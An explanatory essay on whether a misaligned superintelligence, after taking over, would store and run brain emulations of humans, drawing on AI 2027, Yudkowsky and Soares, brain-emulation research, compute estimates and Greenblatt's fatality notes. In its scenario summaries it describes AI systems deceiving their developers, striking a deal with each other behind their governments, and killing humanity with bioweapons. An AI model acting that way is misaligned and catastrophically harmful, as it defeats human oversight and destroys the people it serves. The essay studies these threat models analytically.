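# Why a misaligned superintelligence might run simulations of humans, or never run them

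## What would it mean to store humans, and then to run them?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which an artificial intelligence gains control of the world's resources and people lose the power to stop it. In many accounts, humanity then dies out or is displaced. In some of these, the AI keeps information about the dead on its computers, such as brain scans or copies of their genomes and writings. A sufficiently detailed brain scan might let a computer rebuild a working mind, so these accounts leave open whether the AI would ever run the scans as minds, and for what purpose. No AI of the required kind exists and nobody has emulated a human brain, so no answer can be tested. The available material consists of arguments and some neuroscience about what a brain scan would need to contain.

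An AI is misaligned when its goals are not the ones its makers intended. Developers train modern AI systems by reinforcing some behaviour and discouraging other behaviour, and the resulting goals may differ from what they had in mind. Bradley and Saad (2024), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, describe the danger as a mismatch with human values that ends in catastrophe. The mismatch need not involve hatred of people. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, a detailed fictional forecast, imagine an AI whose goals are "a confusing mess of drives and heuristics and ideals" left over from training, including research, coding and impressing automated graders. They also think it quite plausible that such an AI would care about human well-being to some extent. Misalignment alone therefore tells us very little about how an AI would treat stored human minds.

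A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything. The one in the AI 2027 scenario surpasses the best human experts in every field by mid-2028, and its copies think about 200 times faster than a person, so they fit roughly a century of activity into six months. Such a system could presumably finish the brain science that people have begun, so the limits of present neuroscience are weak evidence about what it could do with a brain scan. But it could not recover information that no longer exists. McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, compare a badly decayed brain to Linear A, an ancient script that nobody can decipher because too little of it survives.

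### Who has proposed this

AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published on 3 April 2025, has two endings. In the "race" ending, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, finds signs that its AI is deceiving it but carries on because a Chinese rival is only months behind. The American and Chinese AIs later make their own deal and hand over to a joint successor, Consensus-1, which both governments believe will serve them. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities and triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the few survivors. Robots then scan the victims' brains, "placing copies in memory for future study or revival". By 2035 machines are spreading through the solar system, and a memory bank holds genomes and, "when appropriate", brain scans of humans and other species. The scenario doesn't mention anyone running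 the scans.

A footnote about the scanning reads, "Arguably this means only a few people actually died. Arguably." This claim depends on two assumptions, that the scans contain enough information to rebuild each person and that a rebuilt person would be the one who died. McKenzie and colleagues asked about identity in a survey of 22 people who work in biostasis, the preservation of human bodies or brains in the hope of later revival. Even this sympathetic group disagreed about whether an emulation would count as genuine revival.

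Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence would kill everyone. In the book's online supplement, on a page titled *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, they mostly reject the title's suggestion. But they allow that an AI might preserve brains, or keep a digital file of how people's atoms used to be arranged, and they mention "exotic scenarios" in which "emulations of humans get run in a controlled setting every once in a while". They also imagine an AI selling its record of Earth to aliens. They add that most of these endings are not happy.

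Storing humans is part of the main storyline in one ending of AI 2027, which offers that ending as a best guess at one of many possible futures. Yudkowsky and Soares treat storage as an exception to their simpler expectation that the AI just kills everyone. Neither text estimates how likely the AI would be to run the stored records, or gives much of an argument that it would. AI 2027 has only one sentence on the scanning. Serious writers have described this scenario, but that is little evidence that it would happen.

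### What a record would have to contain

The standard vocabulary comes from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adopts its central distinction. An emulation matches a brain's behaviour by reproducing the internal causes of that behaviour, at some chosen level of biological detail. The 2025 report uses "simulation" for a program that matches the behaviour by any means. "Lookalike" is a safer word here, because "simulated human" will cover any human mind that runs on a computer, copied or new.

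A genome is the most compact record of a person and holds the least about the individual. Identical twins have nearly the same genome but don't share memories. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, while the brain has something like a hundred trillion synapses (the junctions through which nerve cells signal to one another), so the genome is too small to record the particular connections formed over a lifetime. An AI with only a genome could perhaps grow a body or model the growth of a brain, but the result would be a new person, related to the dead one roughly as a twin is.

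Writings, photographs and video record things about a person that the genome lacks, but only from the outside. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a language model trained on someone's diary. It can reproduce the author's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent something plausible, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. They attribute the failure to missing information, since a diary contains far less than it would take to identify the brain that wrote it. Greater intelligence would not remove this limit. A superintelligence might construct an entire human mind that would have written exactly that diary, and the result could be a simulated human in the full sense. But a great many different minds would fit the same pages, and the AI could not tell from the diary which of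 them had lived.

A map of the brain's connections, or connectome, comes much closer. To make one, researchers fix a dead brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, image each slice and trace every cell from one slice to the next. The method has produced complete maps for worms and fruit flies. In humans, the largest piece mapped so far is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Even a complete connectome omits much of what determines how strongly one cell drives another. The electron microscopes that researchers normally use capture little about which chemical signals a synapse uses, which receptors receive them or how channels are distributed in a cell's membrane.

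Researchers disagree about how much that gap matters. A group at UC Berkeley built a working model of the fruit fly brain from its wiring diagram in 2024, and *Notable progress has been made in whole brain emulation*, a LessWrong post, treats the result as a sign that structure alone determines much of what a brain does. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) is more cautious. The model's activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well when the researchers gave it simulated sugar signals, and it reproduced an act of feeding and grooming. But most of the virtual brain was silent at the time, and it did not fly, learn or court a mate. What the model lacked matters most here, because a rebuilt person would need their own memories and not just human reflexes.

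The most detailed record would include the state of the synapses and the relevant molecules as well as the wiring. There is decent evidence that such a static record could hold long-term memory. During a surgical procedure called deep hypothermic circulatory arrest, the brain's electrical activity stops for a time, and *Structural brain preservation* (2024) notes that patients recover without major damage to long-term memory or personality. Whatever stores those memories must therefore persist without electrical activity. Short-term memory more likely depends on ongoing activity, so a person rebuilt from a scan would probably not remember the moments before death.

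Neuroscientists disagree about whether a static record of a brain would be enough to recover its memories. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 of them. Of these, 70.5% agreed that long-term memories are stored mainly in neurons' connections and synaptic strengths. But only 45.6% agreed, and 32.1% disagreed, that anyone could in principle read a specific memory from a complete static snapshot of a brain, including its biomolecules. The median estimate of the chance of decoding at least some memories from a brain well preserved with chemical fixing and deep cooling was 41%, but answers clustered around 75% and 10%, so relatively few respondents gave estimates near the median. The median estimate for successfully emulating a brain from its preserved structure was also about 40%. Fewer than one in ten of the people the survey reached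 took part, so the exact figures should be treated with caution. The disagreement still matters for a superintelligence, because respondents were judging whether the information is there at all, and better tools cannot recover information that a scan does not contain.

Decay adds a practical limit. McKenzie and colleagues asked their practitioners when it would become impossible to trace 95% of a brain's synapses to their cells, given ice or refrigeration within minutes of cardiac arrest. Most thought the chance that it was impossible would reach 50% between three hours and five days after the arrest. In AI 2027, billions of people die and their bodies aren't cooled promptly. Enough robots might reach most of the bodies in time, but some of the scans in that memory bank would be too poor for emulating a particular person.

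Even an excellent brain scan cannot be run without knowing the rules by which neurons compute and change. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, an online essay, calls this knowledge "functionalization" and separates it from scanning, which captures the state of one brain. Each person would need a separate scan, but the rules would presumably be much the same for everyone, so an AI could work them out once, perhaps from animals, long after the last human had died. Zanichelli and colleagues set a high minimum standard for calling a model an emulation, which includes verified connections, diverse cell types, connections that grow and disappear, interacting chemical signals and time steps of microseconds or less. They add that a model could meet this standard and still be an inaccurate copy.

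### Keeping, running, and the manner of running

An AI that scanned humans would not necessarily simulate them. Whether to keep the records, whether to run them and how to run them are separate decisions, and an AI could have a reason for one without having a reason for the next.

Keeping a scan of a human takes data storage, a great deal of it for a full brain map, and little else. It also leaves the other decisions open, since an AI can run a stored scan a thousand years later but can't run one it has deleted. In the race ending, Consensus-1 could store the scans in 2030 without yet knowing how to run one, or whether it would ever want to.

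Running a record means executing it so that the mental processes themselves take place, but a record can also be used without being run. AI 2027 refers to "study or revival", which are two different uses, and study might mean counting connections, comparing brains or decoding a memory from the data. The neuroscientists' survey also had separate questions about reading a memory out of a preserved brain and building an emulation from one.

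The boundary is less clear when the aim is prediction. Suppose an AI wants to know how a certain general would have answered an ultimatum. A crude statistical model of the general might be enough, and nobody would call that running him. But if the AI adds detail until the model reproduces the causal processes in his brain, the model has become an emulation, even if the AI only wanted a prediction. Nobody knows how much detail the model would need before it had a mind. Zanichelli and colleagues list which biological details a faithful emulation needs among the field's unresolved problems, and they don't cover consciousness in their report.

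Running a stored human involves choosing how many copies to run, how fast and for how long, what surroundings the simulated person perceives and what the person remembers. Bradley and Saad show how much these choices matter in their story of Emma, a fictional brain emulation whose makers hope to solve humanity's most pressing problems. For the sake of safety, they test her in virtual worlds, trick her into thinking that she has escaped, and erase her memory and adjust her parameters when she chooses badly. The "controlled setting" that Yudkowsky and Soares mention could be just as strange for the person inside it, and a reader can't tell from the word "emulation" alone what kind of life that person would have.

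### Humans that nobody recorded

Emma is also not a copy of any one person, because her makers scan the brains of thousands of volunteers and set many of her parameters to the averages. She begins as an incoherent composite, passes through something like dreaming or psychosis, and reaches steady thought only after the computational equivalent of millions of years of biological processing. Emma is invented, but Schons expects that real researchers will also have to pool data from many brains, so the first human emulations will probably be generic and preserve nobody's personality. The nearest thing so far, a 2024 simulation at Fudan University with 86 billion model neurons, took its wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain at a resolution about a million times coarser than a cell, so it doesn't reproduce any particular person.

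An AI that understood human brains well enough could generate new simulated humans without a usable record of anyone, so deleting every brain scan would not rule out simulations. Keeping the scans would not make simulations likely either. The kind of human the AI would need to simulate depends on its purpose. It would need a good record of a particular person to find out what they knew or to bring them back. To learn how humans behave in general, it may need only typical humans, which it could generate itself.

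In the race ending, the AI makes a biological version of the same choice. By 2035 it keeps bioengineered creatures, as different from humans as corgis are from wolves, who sit in office-like rooms all day and excitedly approve of its work. This satisfies some of its drives. The AI built these creatures from scratch even though it had scans of billions of actual humans in its memory bank.

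## How much computing would running all of humanity take?

The computing power needed to simulate a human depends on how closely the program has to follow the biology of the brain. Researchers usually measure it in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition. AI Impacts (2015), a research group that studies the future of AI, collected published estimates for one human brain, ranging from 10¹² (a trillion) to 10²⁸ FLOP/s. At the lowest estimate, one of today's largest data centres could run the population of a large country, while at the highest, all the AI chips in the world together could not run one person.

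### Why estimates for one brain differ

Neurons signal to one another by sending brief electrical spikes across synapses. Most estimates of the computing needed to model a brain multiply the number of synapses by the average number of spikes each one receives per second and the number of operations it takes to model the arrival of one spike. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. If each receives 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, and each arrival takes 1 to 100 operations, the total for one brain is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

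Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, finds that range plausible. He consulted more than 30 experts for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software, and he puts the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ at under 10%. He calls his numbers back-of-the-envelope calculations and notes that his training is in philosophy. Nine earlier estimates he lists use some version of the same multiplication and differ mainly in synapse counts and firing rates. Their rough agreement is weak evidence, because if the method leaves out something important, all nine are wrong in the same direction.

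The number of operations per spike depends on how much biology is simulated. In a 2005 estimate for what Carlsmith describes as a personality-level simulation, Ray Kurzweil allowed 1,000 calculations per spike to cover interactions in the dendrites, the branches where a neuron receives signals. That raised his total to 10¹⁹. Henry Markram, who led a large project to simulate rat cortex, has put a real-time simulation of the brain's molecules at about 4 × 10²⁹.

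Sandberg and Bostrom laid out the whole ladder in their 2008 roadmap. For each level of detail they estimated how many things a model would have to track and how often it would have to update them. The cheapest level came to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and the most expensive, which follows the random behaviour of single molecules, came to 10⁴³. According to AI Impacts, the people at the workshop behind the roadmap considered three levels most plausible:

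- about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for a network of neurons that send each other spikes through synapses of varying strength;
- about 10²² for a model that also follows voltages and ion channels along each neuron's branches;
- about 10²⁵ for a model that adds the chemistry inside the cells.

The poll was informal, and Carlsmith suspects that the choice of attendees affected the result. He also noticed that the lowest of the three figures doesn't fit the roadmap's method. Multiplying 10¹⁵ items by 10 operations each and 1,000 updates a second gives 10¹⁹, ten times the printed number.

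The brain's energy use offers a separate check. Landauer's principle, a result in thermodynamics, sets the minimum heat a computer must release to erase one bit of information, which is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can't erase more than about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. (A 2016 calculation by Sandberg, which Carlsmith cites, reaches 1.6 × 10²² because it uses a lower energy per bit.) Carlsmith thinks the true computing requirement is unlikely to exceed this kind of limit, although he doesn't consider the argument airtight.

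But the energy limit applies to what the brain computes, and simulating its chemistry can take far more computation. Molecules in a neuron move on their own, while a computer simulating them has to calculate every update. So 10²⁵ operations per second could be a reasonable estimate for a chemical model of the brain even if thinking requires far fewer.

Experts disagree about which of these models an AI would need, and Carlsmith attributes much of the disagreement to their starting assumptions. Some start with simple models that have had some success and ask for evidence that more detail is needed, while others start with the full complexity of the cell and ask for evidence that simplifying it is safe. Current neuroscience can't give either side much evidence, so their answers depend largely on where they start. Simulating a small animal could eventually provide a test, but when Carlsmith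 wrote, nobody had a simulated roundworm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations, even though the worm has only 302 neurons and its wiring had been public since 1986.

The popular figure of 10¹⁵ also measures something slightly different from the computing an AI would need to run stored humans. Carlsmith estimated the computing needed to match a brain's performance on tasks, and he explicitly left out consciousness and whether the result would be the same person as some particular human. A program that talks and works like a typical human might run at 10¹⁵, but an emulation that preserves one dead person's memories and temperament could well need more. Kurzweil meant his figure of 10¹⁹, which is 10,000 times higher, as an upper bound for a simulation at that level.

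The computing needed could also be lower than 10¹⁵. Carlsmith compares his method to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many bricks are enough for a bridge but not how few would do. Brains did not evolve to be easy to run on computer chips, so a superintelligence might find a way to reproduce the same mind with far fewer operations.

### What newer emulation work has changed

Zanichelli and colleagues still describe the hardware requirements as "radically uncertain", because the necessary level of detail is as unsettled as it was in 2008. But they add estimates of the computing needed for two specific models. The less demanding model treats each neuron as a single point that collects incoming signals and fires when it has enough. The more demanding one divides each neuron into five compartments with their own ion currents and lets synapses weaken or strengthen briefly with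 use. They expect simulating a human brain to require a very large computer cluster, but no larger than the biggest AI clusters. Their example is Colossus, xAI's data centre, whose first 100,000 chips could in theory exceed 10²⁰ FLOP/s at low precision.

Neither model includes the lasting changes in synapses that store new memories, so a person simulated with either one might remember childhood but could not remember the previous week. That might not matter if the simulation only had to answer a single question, but it would matter if the person were meant to live anything like a life. Zanichelli and colleagues also warn that very detailed models could need hundreds of compartments per neuron instead of five, which would increase the computing required in proportion.

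Researchers have also measured the speed of simplified models at close to human scale. The Fudan group's whole-brain simulation ran on 14,012 graphics chips and took 65 to 119 seconds to simulate one second of brain activity. An earlier model of the cerebellum alone, with 68 billion neurons, used 82,944 nodes of Japan's K supercomputer and ran 578 times slower than real time.

Brain simulations are limited more by moving data than by arithmetic. Chips have to fetch the state of each synapse from memory and pass spikes to one another. Over the past two decades, the average growth every two years has been 3-fold for peak arithmetic speed, but only 1.6-fold for memory bandwidth and 1.4-fold for the links between chips. Carlsmith's estimates assume that memory and communication are plentiful, so a brain that needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s under that assumption will need real hardware with a higher rating.

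Better programming, however, could reduce the computing needed. Most simulations update every synapse about 10,000 times a second, although most synapses are idle at any given moment. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that updating synapses only when a spike arrives could cut the computation by a few orders of magnitude. These results make it easier to estimate how much computing a particular model of the brain would need, but most of the range comes from uncertainty about which model would be good enough.

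### Running everyone on today's machines

About 8.2 billion people are alive. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, running all of them in real time would take 8.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, and at 10²² each it would take 8.2 × 10³¹.

The best public estimate of existing AI hardware comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the world had more than 15 million "H100 equivalents", a unit based on a widely used Nvidia chip, and that this hardware needed over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City uses. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* rates one H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, so 15 million of them come to about 3 × 10²² operations per second.

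| FLOP/s per person | FLOP/s for 8.2 billion people | People the January 2026 stock could run in real time |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 8.2 × 10²⁴ | 30 million |
| 10¹⁸ | 8.2 × 10²⁷ | 30,000 |
| 10²² | 8.2 × 10³¹ | 3 |
| 10²⁵ | 8.2 × 10³⁴ | less than 1 |

The last column is optimistic because it uses the chips' peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. An emulation would probably need more precise numbers, which an H100 handles at half that speed or less. Even so, the world's AI hardware falls short of running everyone by a factor of about 280 at the lowest rate in the table and nearly 3 billion at 10²² per person.

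At the efficiency of today's chips, simulating everyone at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each would draw about 2.8 terawatts, most of the electricity that the world's power stations produce. At 10²² FLOP/s each, it would draw more than 150 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches Earth, so it could not be done on this planet without much more efficient chips.

Memory is at least as serious a problem. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simulated mouse neuron takes 15 to 30 kilobytes. If human neurons needed the same, one running person would take 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, and all of humanity would take roughly 700 to 1,300 times the 16 zettabytes that all the world's storage devices could hold in 2025. Brain scans are even larger. An image of one human brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres takes up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes before compression, so the world could store about seven of them. Compression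 might shrink each image by a factor of 100 or more, and an AI that understood brains might keep only the wiring and the strengths of the synapses. But even at one petabyte per person, everyone's scans would fill the world's storage 500 times over. Building the memory bank that AI 2027 places in 2030 would take an enormous construction programme of its own.

Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025. If it kept tripling every year, it would be large enough to run everyone at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per person about five years after January 2026, and at 10²² after about twenty. Nobody knows whether chip factories and power stations could keep up that pace, or whether an AI that had just killed its human workforce would build faster or slower than people did.

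In AI 2027 the takeover comes in mid-2030. On the tripling trend, Consensus-1 would then control about 4 × 10²⁴ operations per second, half of what it would need to run everyone at 10¹⁵ each. Even running half of humanity would require switching off every other program on Earth, including itself. If each person needs 10²², it could run only a few hundred people that way. At 10¹⁴ each, near the low end of the range that Carlsmith finds plausible, running everyone would take only about a fifth of its operations per second, although memory might still run out first. An AI therefore couldn't run all of humanity in real time immediately after a takeover if a brain needs 10¹⁵ operations per second or more, but perhaps could if it needs much less.

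### Running people slowly, or only a few of them

An AI could run people slower than real time. If a simulated person's surroundings slow down along with their brain, they have no way to notice. At 1/280 of normal speed, the hardware of January 2026 could in principle run all 8.2 billion people at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, and one day of their lives would take about nine months. At 10²² FLOP/s each, the same day would take more than seven million years.

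Running the simulation more slowly reduces the number of processors an AI needs at once. It doesn't reduce the number of operations in a day of someone's life, so it saves no energy per simulated day. It doesn't reduce memory either, since a mind has the same number of synapses at any speed, although the AI could keep most people in slower storage and load them in turns.

Simulating fewer people saves much more computing. A thousand people at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each would need about 500 H100s, a modest cluster by current standards. At 10¹⁸ FLOP/s each, they would need about half a million, or around 3% of the world's stock in January 2026. A complete 80-year life at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s takes about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, which that whole stock could do in 85 seconds. But if each brain takes 10²² FLOP/s, one life would take the same stock 27 years, and a newly victorious AI could not run even a small village.

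Simulated people are at least easy to divide among machines. The chips that simulate one brain have to exchange spikes constantly, but two people in conversation exchange very little information, so an AI could put each person on a separate group of chips with modest links between them. Simulating the surroundings might also take little computing. Nick Bostrom argued in his 2003 paper *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* that human senses take in at most about 10⁸ bits per second, which is very little compared with the computing inside the brain, and that a simulator could fill in the details of the world only where somebody is looking.

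An AI could therefore run the occasional emulation in a controlled setting, as Yudkowsky and Soares imagine, much earlier than it could simulate everyone. If the low estimates are right, it could run a few thousand people on the day it took over with a negligible share of its computing power.

### What a planet or a star could supply

An AI that could build off Earth would have far more computing power available. In the same 2003 paper, Bostrom adopted another author's rough estimate that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10⁴² operations per second. Such a machine could run all 8.2 billion people at 10²² FLOP/s each using less than a ten-billionth of its capacity.

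The figure of 10⁴² operations per second is a guess about engineering that nobody can yet attempt, and heat would be a problem for such a machine. Landauer's limit says that erasing a bit at room temperature releases at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Even at that minimum, and with only one bit erased per operation, the machine would release almost 3 × 10²¹ watts, more than 16,000 times the sunlight that falls on Earth. Erasing a bit takes more energy at higher temperatures, so a machine the size of Jupiter would have to run at about 1,400 kelvin to radiate its heat away. To keep it cooler, the designer would need to spread it over a much larger area or use reversible circuits, which in principle avoid the limit by not erasing information.

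The energy of the Sun gives a firmer ceiling for ordinary, irreversible computing:

- The Sun radiates 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts.
- Erasing one bit at 300 kelvin costs at least 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.69 = 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. (The first number is Boltzmann's constant, and 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2.)
- Dividing the power by the cost per bit gives 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ erasures per second.
- If one floating-point operation erases about 10,000 bits, the ceiling is 1.3 × 10⁴³ FLOP/s.

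Astronomers have measured the Sun's output very precisely, and the minimum energy needed to erase a bit follows from well-tested thermodynamics. The figure of 10,000 bits erased per operation is a guess about how conventional circuits would work. The assumption that any machine could capture all the sunlight and run close to the thermodynamic limit is also a guess. Erasing a bit takes less energy at lower temperatures, but cold surfaces shed heat slowly. At 30 kelvin the AI could erase ten times as many bits with the same power as at 300 kelvin, but it would need radiators with 10,000 times the area.

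The conclusion doesn't depend on any of those guesses. Even if an AI never improved on today's chips, which use about 100 million times Landauer's minimum energy for each operation, it could run about 10³⁹ operations per second with the full output of the Sun. Simulating all of humanity at 10²² FLOP/s per person would take less than a ten-millionth of that. The AI would need around 4 × 10¹⁶ H100s, which at a kilogram each would weigh as much as an asteroid about 30 kilometres across. That would be a lot of material for a civilisation confined to Earth, but an AI that was dismantling planets would have far more than it needed.

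Only the roadmap's highest estimates change this conclusion. At 10³⁰ FLOP/s per person, simulating everyone alive today would take less than a tenth of a percent of the ceiling in the list above. At 10⁴³, where the model follows individual molecules, one person would take nearly all of it. Few people think a mind requires that much, and the brain's own energy use is a strong reason to doubt it. Under nearly every estimate, an AI that controls a star could run everyone with a tiny share of its computing, though that doesn't give it a reason to run them.

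That much computing could simulate even humanity's entire past. Bostrom's paper is mainly about ancestor simulations, simulations of the past detailed enough that the people in them have minds. He assumed that 100 billion people had ever lived, for 50 years each, with 30 million seconds in a year and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second for each brain, and gave the total as 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations. Those factors multiply to between 1.5 × 10³⁴ and 1.5 × 10³⁷, so his published range is more than ten times too low. The error doesn't affect his argument, because the planetary computer would finish the higher total in 15 millionths of a second.

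If each brain took 10²² operations per second, the same machine could simulate all of human history in about a second and a half. The AI hardware of January 2026 would need about 16,000 years to finish even the lowest corrected total. These figures cover only human brains. Re-running the evolution that produced humans would take far more computing, since it would include a vast number of other animals over hundreds of millions of years.

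## If running humans is cheap, why might an AI still decline?

Computing used to run humans can't be used for anything else at the same time, so a sensible AI will run them only if it values the result more than the best other use of that computing. Economists call the value of that best alternative the opportunity cost. The AI might value running humans as an end in itself (terminal value) or because it helps the AI get something else, such as information (instrumental value).

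An AI that controlled a star could run all of humanity at 10²² FLOP/s per person with about six trillionths of its computing power. But that share is still far more than all of today's AI hardware could supply, and the AI could use it for many other things. Much of the disagreement about whether an AI would spare anything for humans is about whether it would treat that much computing power as a tiny fraction or as a large amount.

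### A small fraction of a very large budget

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky disputes the argument that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the Solar System is so big. He imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. To leave a gap for sunlight to reach Earth, it would have to give up about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its energy. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but that doesn't give him a reason to pay. Even if he gave away $77 at a time at random, he would run out of money after about two billion gifts, and there are far more than two billion things he could spend $77 on.

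The analogy shows that needing few resources isn't enough reason for an AI to run humans. It has little bearing on an AI that cares slightly about humans, and Yudkowsky applies it only to goals the spender doesn't care about. He adds that an AI that did want living humans around wouldn't need a big solar system, because all human bodies together use about 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth.

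*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Greenblatt, 2025) considers an AI that does care slightly about humans. Greenblatt disputes the view that a misaligned takeover would almost certainly kill everyone, and puts the chance of human extinction after such a takeover at about 25%. He calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. He estimates that preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach. Keeping people alive in shelters would take less, and keeping them only as uploads (emulations made from their scanned brains) might take about a trillionth or even less.

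The AI would lose these resources mainly through delay. As the universe expands, distant galaxies move permanently out of reach, so an AI that starts expanding a month late will reach slightly fewer of them. In the comments on his post, Greenblatt says the main drawback of uploads for the AI is the time it takes to round people up and scan them before they die. The trillionth is therefore mostly what the AI would lose by making the scans. In the race ending of AI 2027, Consensus-1 has already made them, and running them later would take far fewer resources. Greenblatt estimates that giving humans an entire star would, in the long term, take far less than 10⁻²⁰ of all the resources the AI would reach, and an emulated humanity would need only a small fraction of one star.

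### Would slight caring buy a small share?

Greenblatt expects an AI that cares slightly about humans to spend a small share of its resources on them. One commenter on his post calls this a fallacy, arguing that even a billionth of the reachable universe could be an entire galaxy of a hundred billion stars, and the AI would have other plans for it. In the commenter's example, someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at $0.05 doesn't spend 1% of their fruit budget on apples, but just buys peaches. Even someone who likes some variety might buy only their five favourite fruits, which would leave out apples if they ranked tenth. The commenter thinks Greenblatt assumes without saying so that the AI values each additional galaxy less than the last, or that it has a strong taste for variety.

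Another commenter describes the same problem as a series of separate choices. The AI looks for the best use of each block of resources. Running humans is always an option, but something else always ranks higher.

Greenblatt denies assuming either of those things. By slight caring he means being willing to give up perhaps a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources, even after learning that one is extremely rich. He distinguishes this from the attitude in the fruit example, which he calls a slight preference. He agrees that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would give humans nothing, since it would have no reason to favour the creatures that were using the matter first. But people often care in other ways, and he thinks that even fairly utilitarian people, who judge actions by their total consequences, wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

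His critics reply that humans are a poor guide here. One thinks caring in proportions suits people and "parliaments of subagents" but poorly suits AIs trained by reinforcement learning. Another sees it as a form of scope insensitivity, the human habit of giving a problem about the same weight whatever its size, and argues that a mind with that habit would be worse at many other tasks.

Greenblatt lowered his estimate as the discussion went on. In the original post he gave about an 85% chance that an AI would have at least a small motivation to keep humans alive, whether from its own preferences or from trade with others. He later gave a 35% chance, adding "idk", that AIs care enough in themselves to spend more than one part in 10 billion of their resources on keeping humans alive, and he gave trade a higher chance. One part in 10 billion is a hundred times what he estimated uploads would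 need. The commenter who described the block-by-block choice put the chance of survival through an AI's niceness at no more than about 25%, and personally thought it much lower. These numbers are informed guesses, and neither side has data on how a superintelligence would value things.

The 35% estimate is also about keeping living people alive, and an AI might not extend the same concern to brain scans. Greenblatt's best example is people who would refuse to kill others for gain, but such people might feel no duty to revive the dead.

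### Two AIs with the same budget

An example shows when an AI that cares slightly about humans would run them. Suppose it has a trillion units of computing, and one unit is enough to run every stored human. It can spend each unit on humans or on its favourite activity, say proving theorems, and it gives humans one hundredth of the weight it gives theorems.

A linear AI values every additional unit as much as the one before. If it spends *t* units on theorems and *h* on humans, the total value is

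*t* + 0.01*h*.

The linear AI loses 1 in value and gains 0.01 for each unit of resources it moves from theorems to humans, so it puts everything into theorems and never runs anyone, whether it has ten units or 10³⁰. A more efficient way to emulate brains could change this, because each unit would then produce more human life. If the resources needed for emulation fell more than a hundredfold while theorems took as many as before, the AI would put everything into simulated humans instead.

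A second AI has diminishing returns, which means that each additional unit is worth less to it than the last. Its total value might be

ln(*t*) + 0.01 ln(1 + *h*),

where ln is the natural logarithm, a function that rises more and more slowly. When this AI has spent its whole trillion on theorems, the last unit adds only 10⁻¹². The first unit on humans would add about 0.01, which is ten billion times as much. So it moves computing to humans until both uses give the same return, and ends up spending about 9.9 billion units on them, or nearly 1% of its budget. It would run the humans even if it gave them a weight of only two trillionths, which would buy exactly one unit.

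The AIs in this example differ only in how they value additional computing. Combining the two formulas gives a third case, in which the AI has diminishing returns on humans but not on theorems. The first unit of computing it uses for humans is worth 0.01 to it, and every unit it uses for theorems is worth 1, so it runs no humans. An easily satisfied preference for humans doesn't help if the AI also has a goal it can never satisfy.

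| How the AI values computing | When it runs the stored humans | Effect of a bigger budget |
|---|---|---|
| Constant returns on everything | Only if humans are the best use of a unit | None |
| Diminishing returns on everything | If the weight on humans is above one trillionth | A smaller weight is enough |
| Diminishing returns on humans only | Only if the first unit of humans beats a unit of theorems | None |
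| A fixed share set aside for humans | If the share is at least one trillionth | A smaller share is enough |

Other goals also leave less computing for simulating humans, as one commenter on Greenblatt's post pointed out. Suppose the AI with diminishing returns has a billion goals it cares about as much as theorems. Each goal gets about 1,000 units and humans get nine, so the run still happens. If it has a trillion such goals, each gets one unit and humans get none.

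Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine that training leaves an AI with a jumble of drives, but people disagree about which kind of AI this makes more likely. In the MIRI essay, Yudkowsky argues that if an AI has a hundred different wants, probably at least one of them will always be a little better satisfied by using more energy. That is the third row of the table, where humans get nothing unless the AI prefers running them to spending the same energy on its insatiable want. But this conclusion depends on the AI adding all its wants together. If its drives instead bargain like parties in a coalition, even a weak one might win a share of the energy, which is the fourth row.

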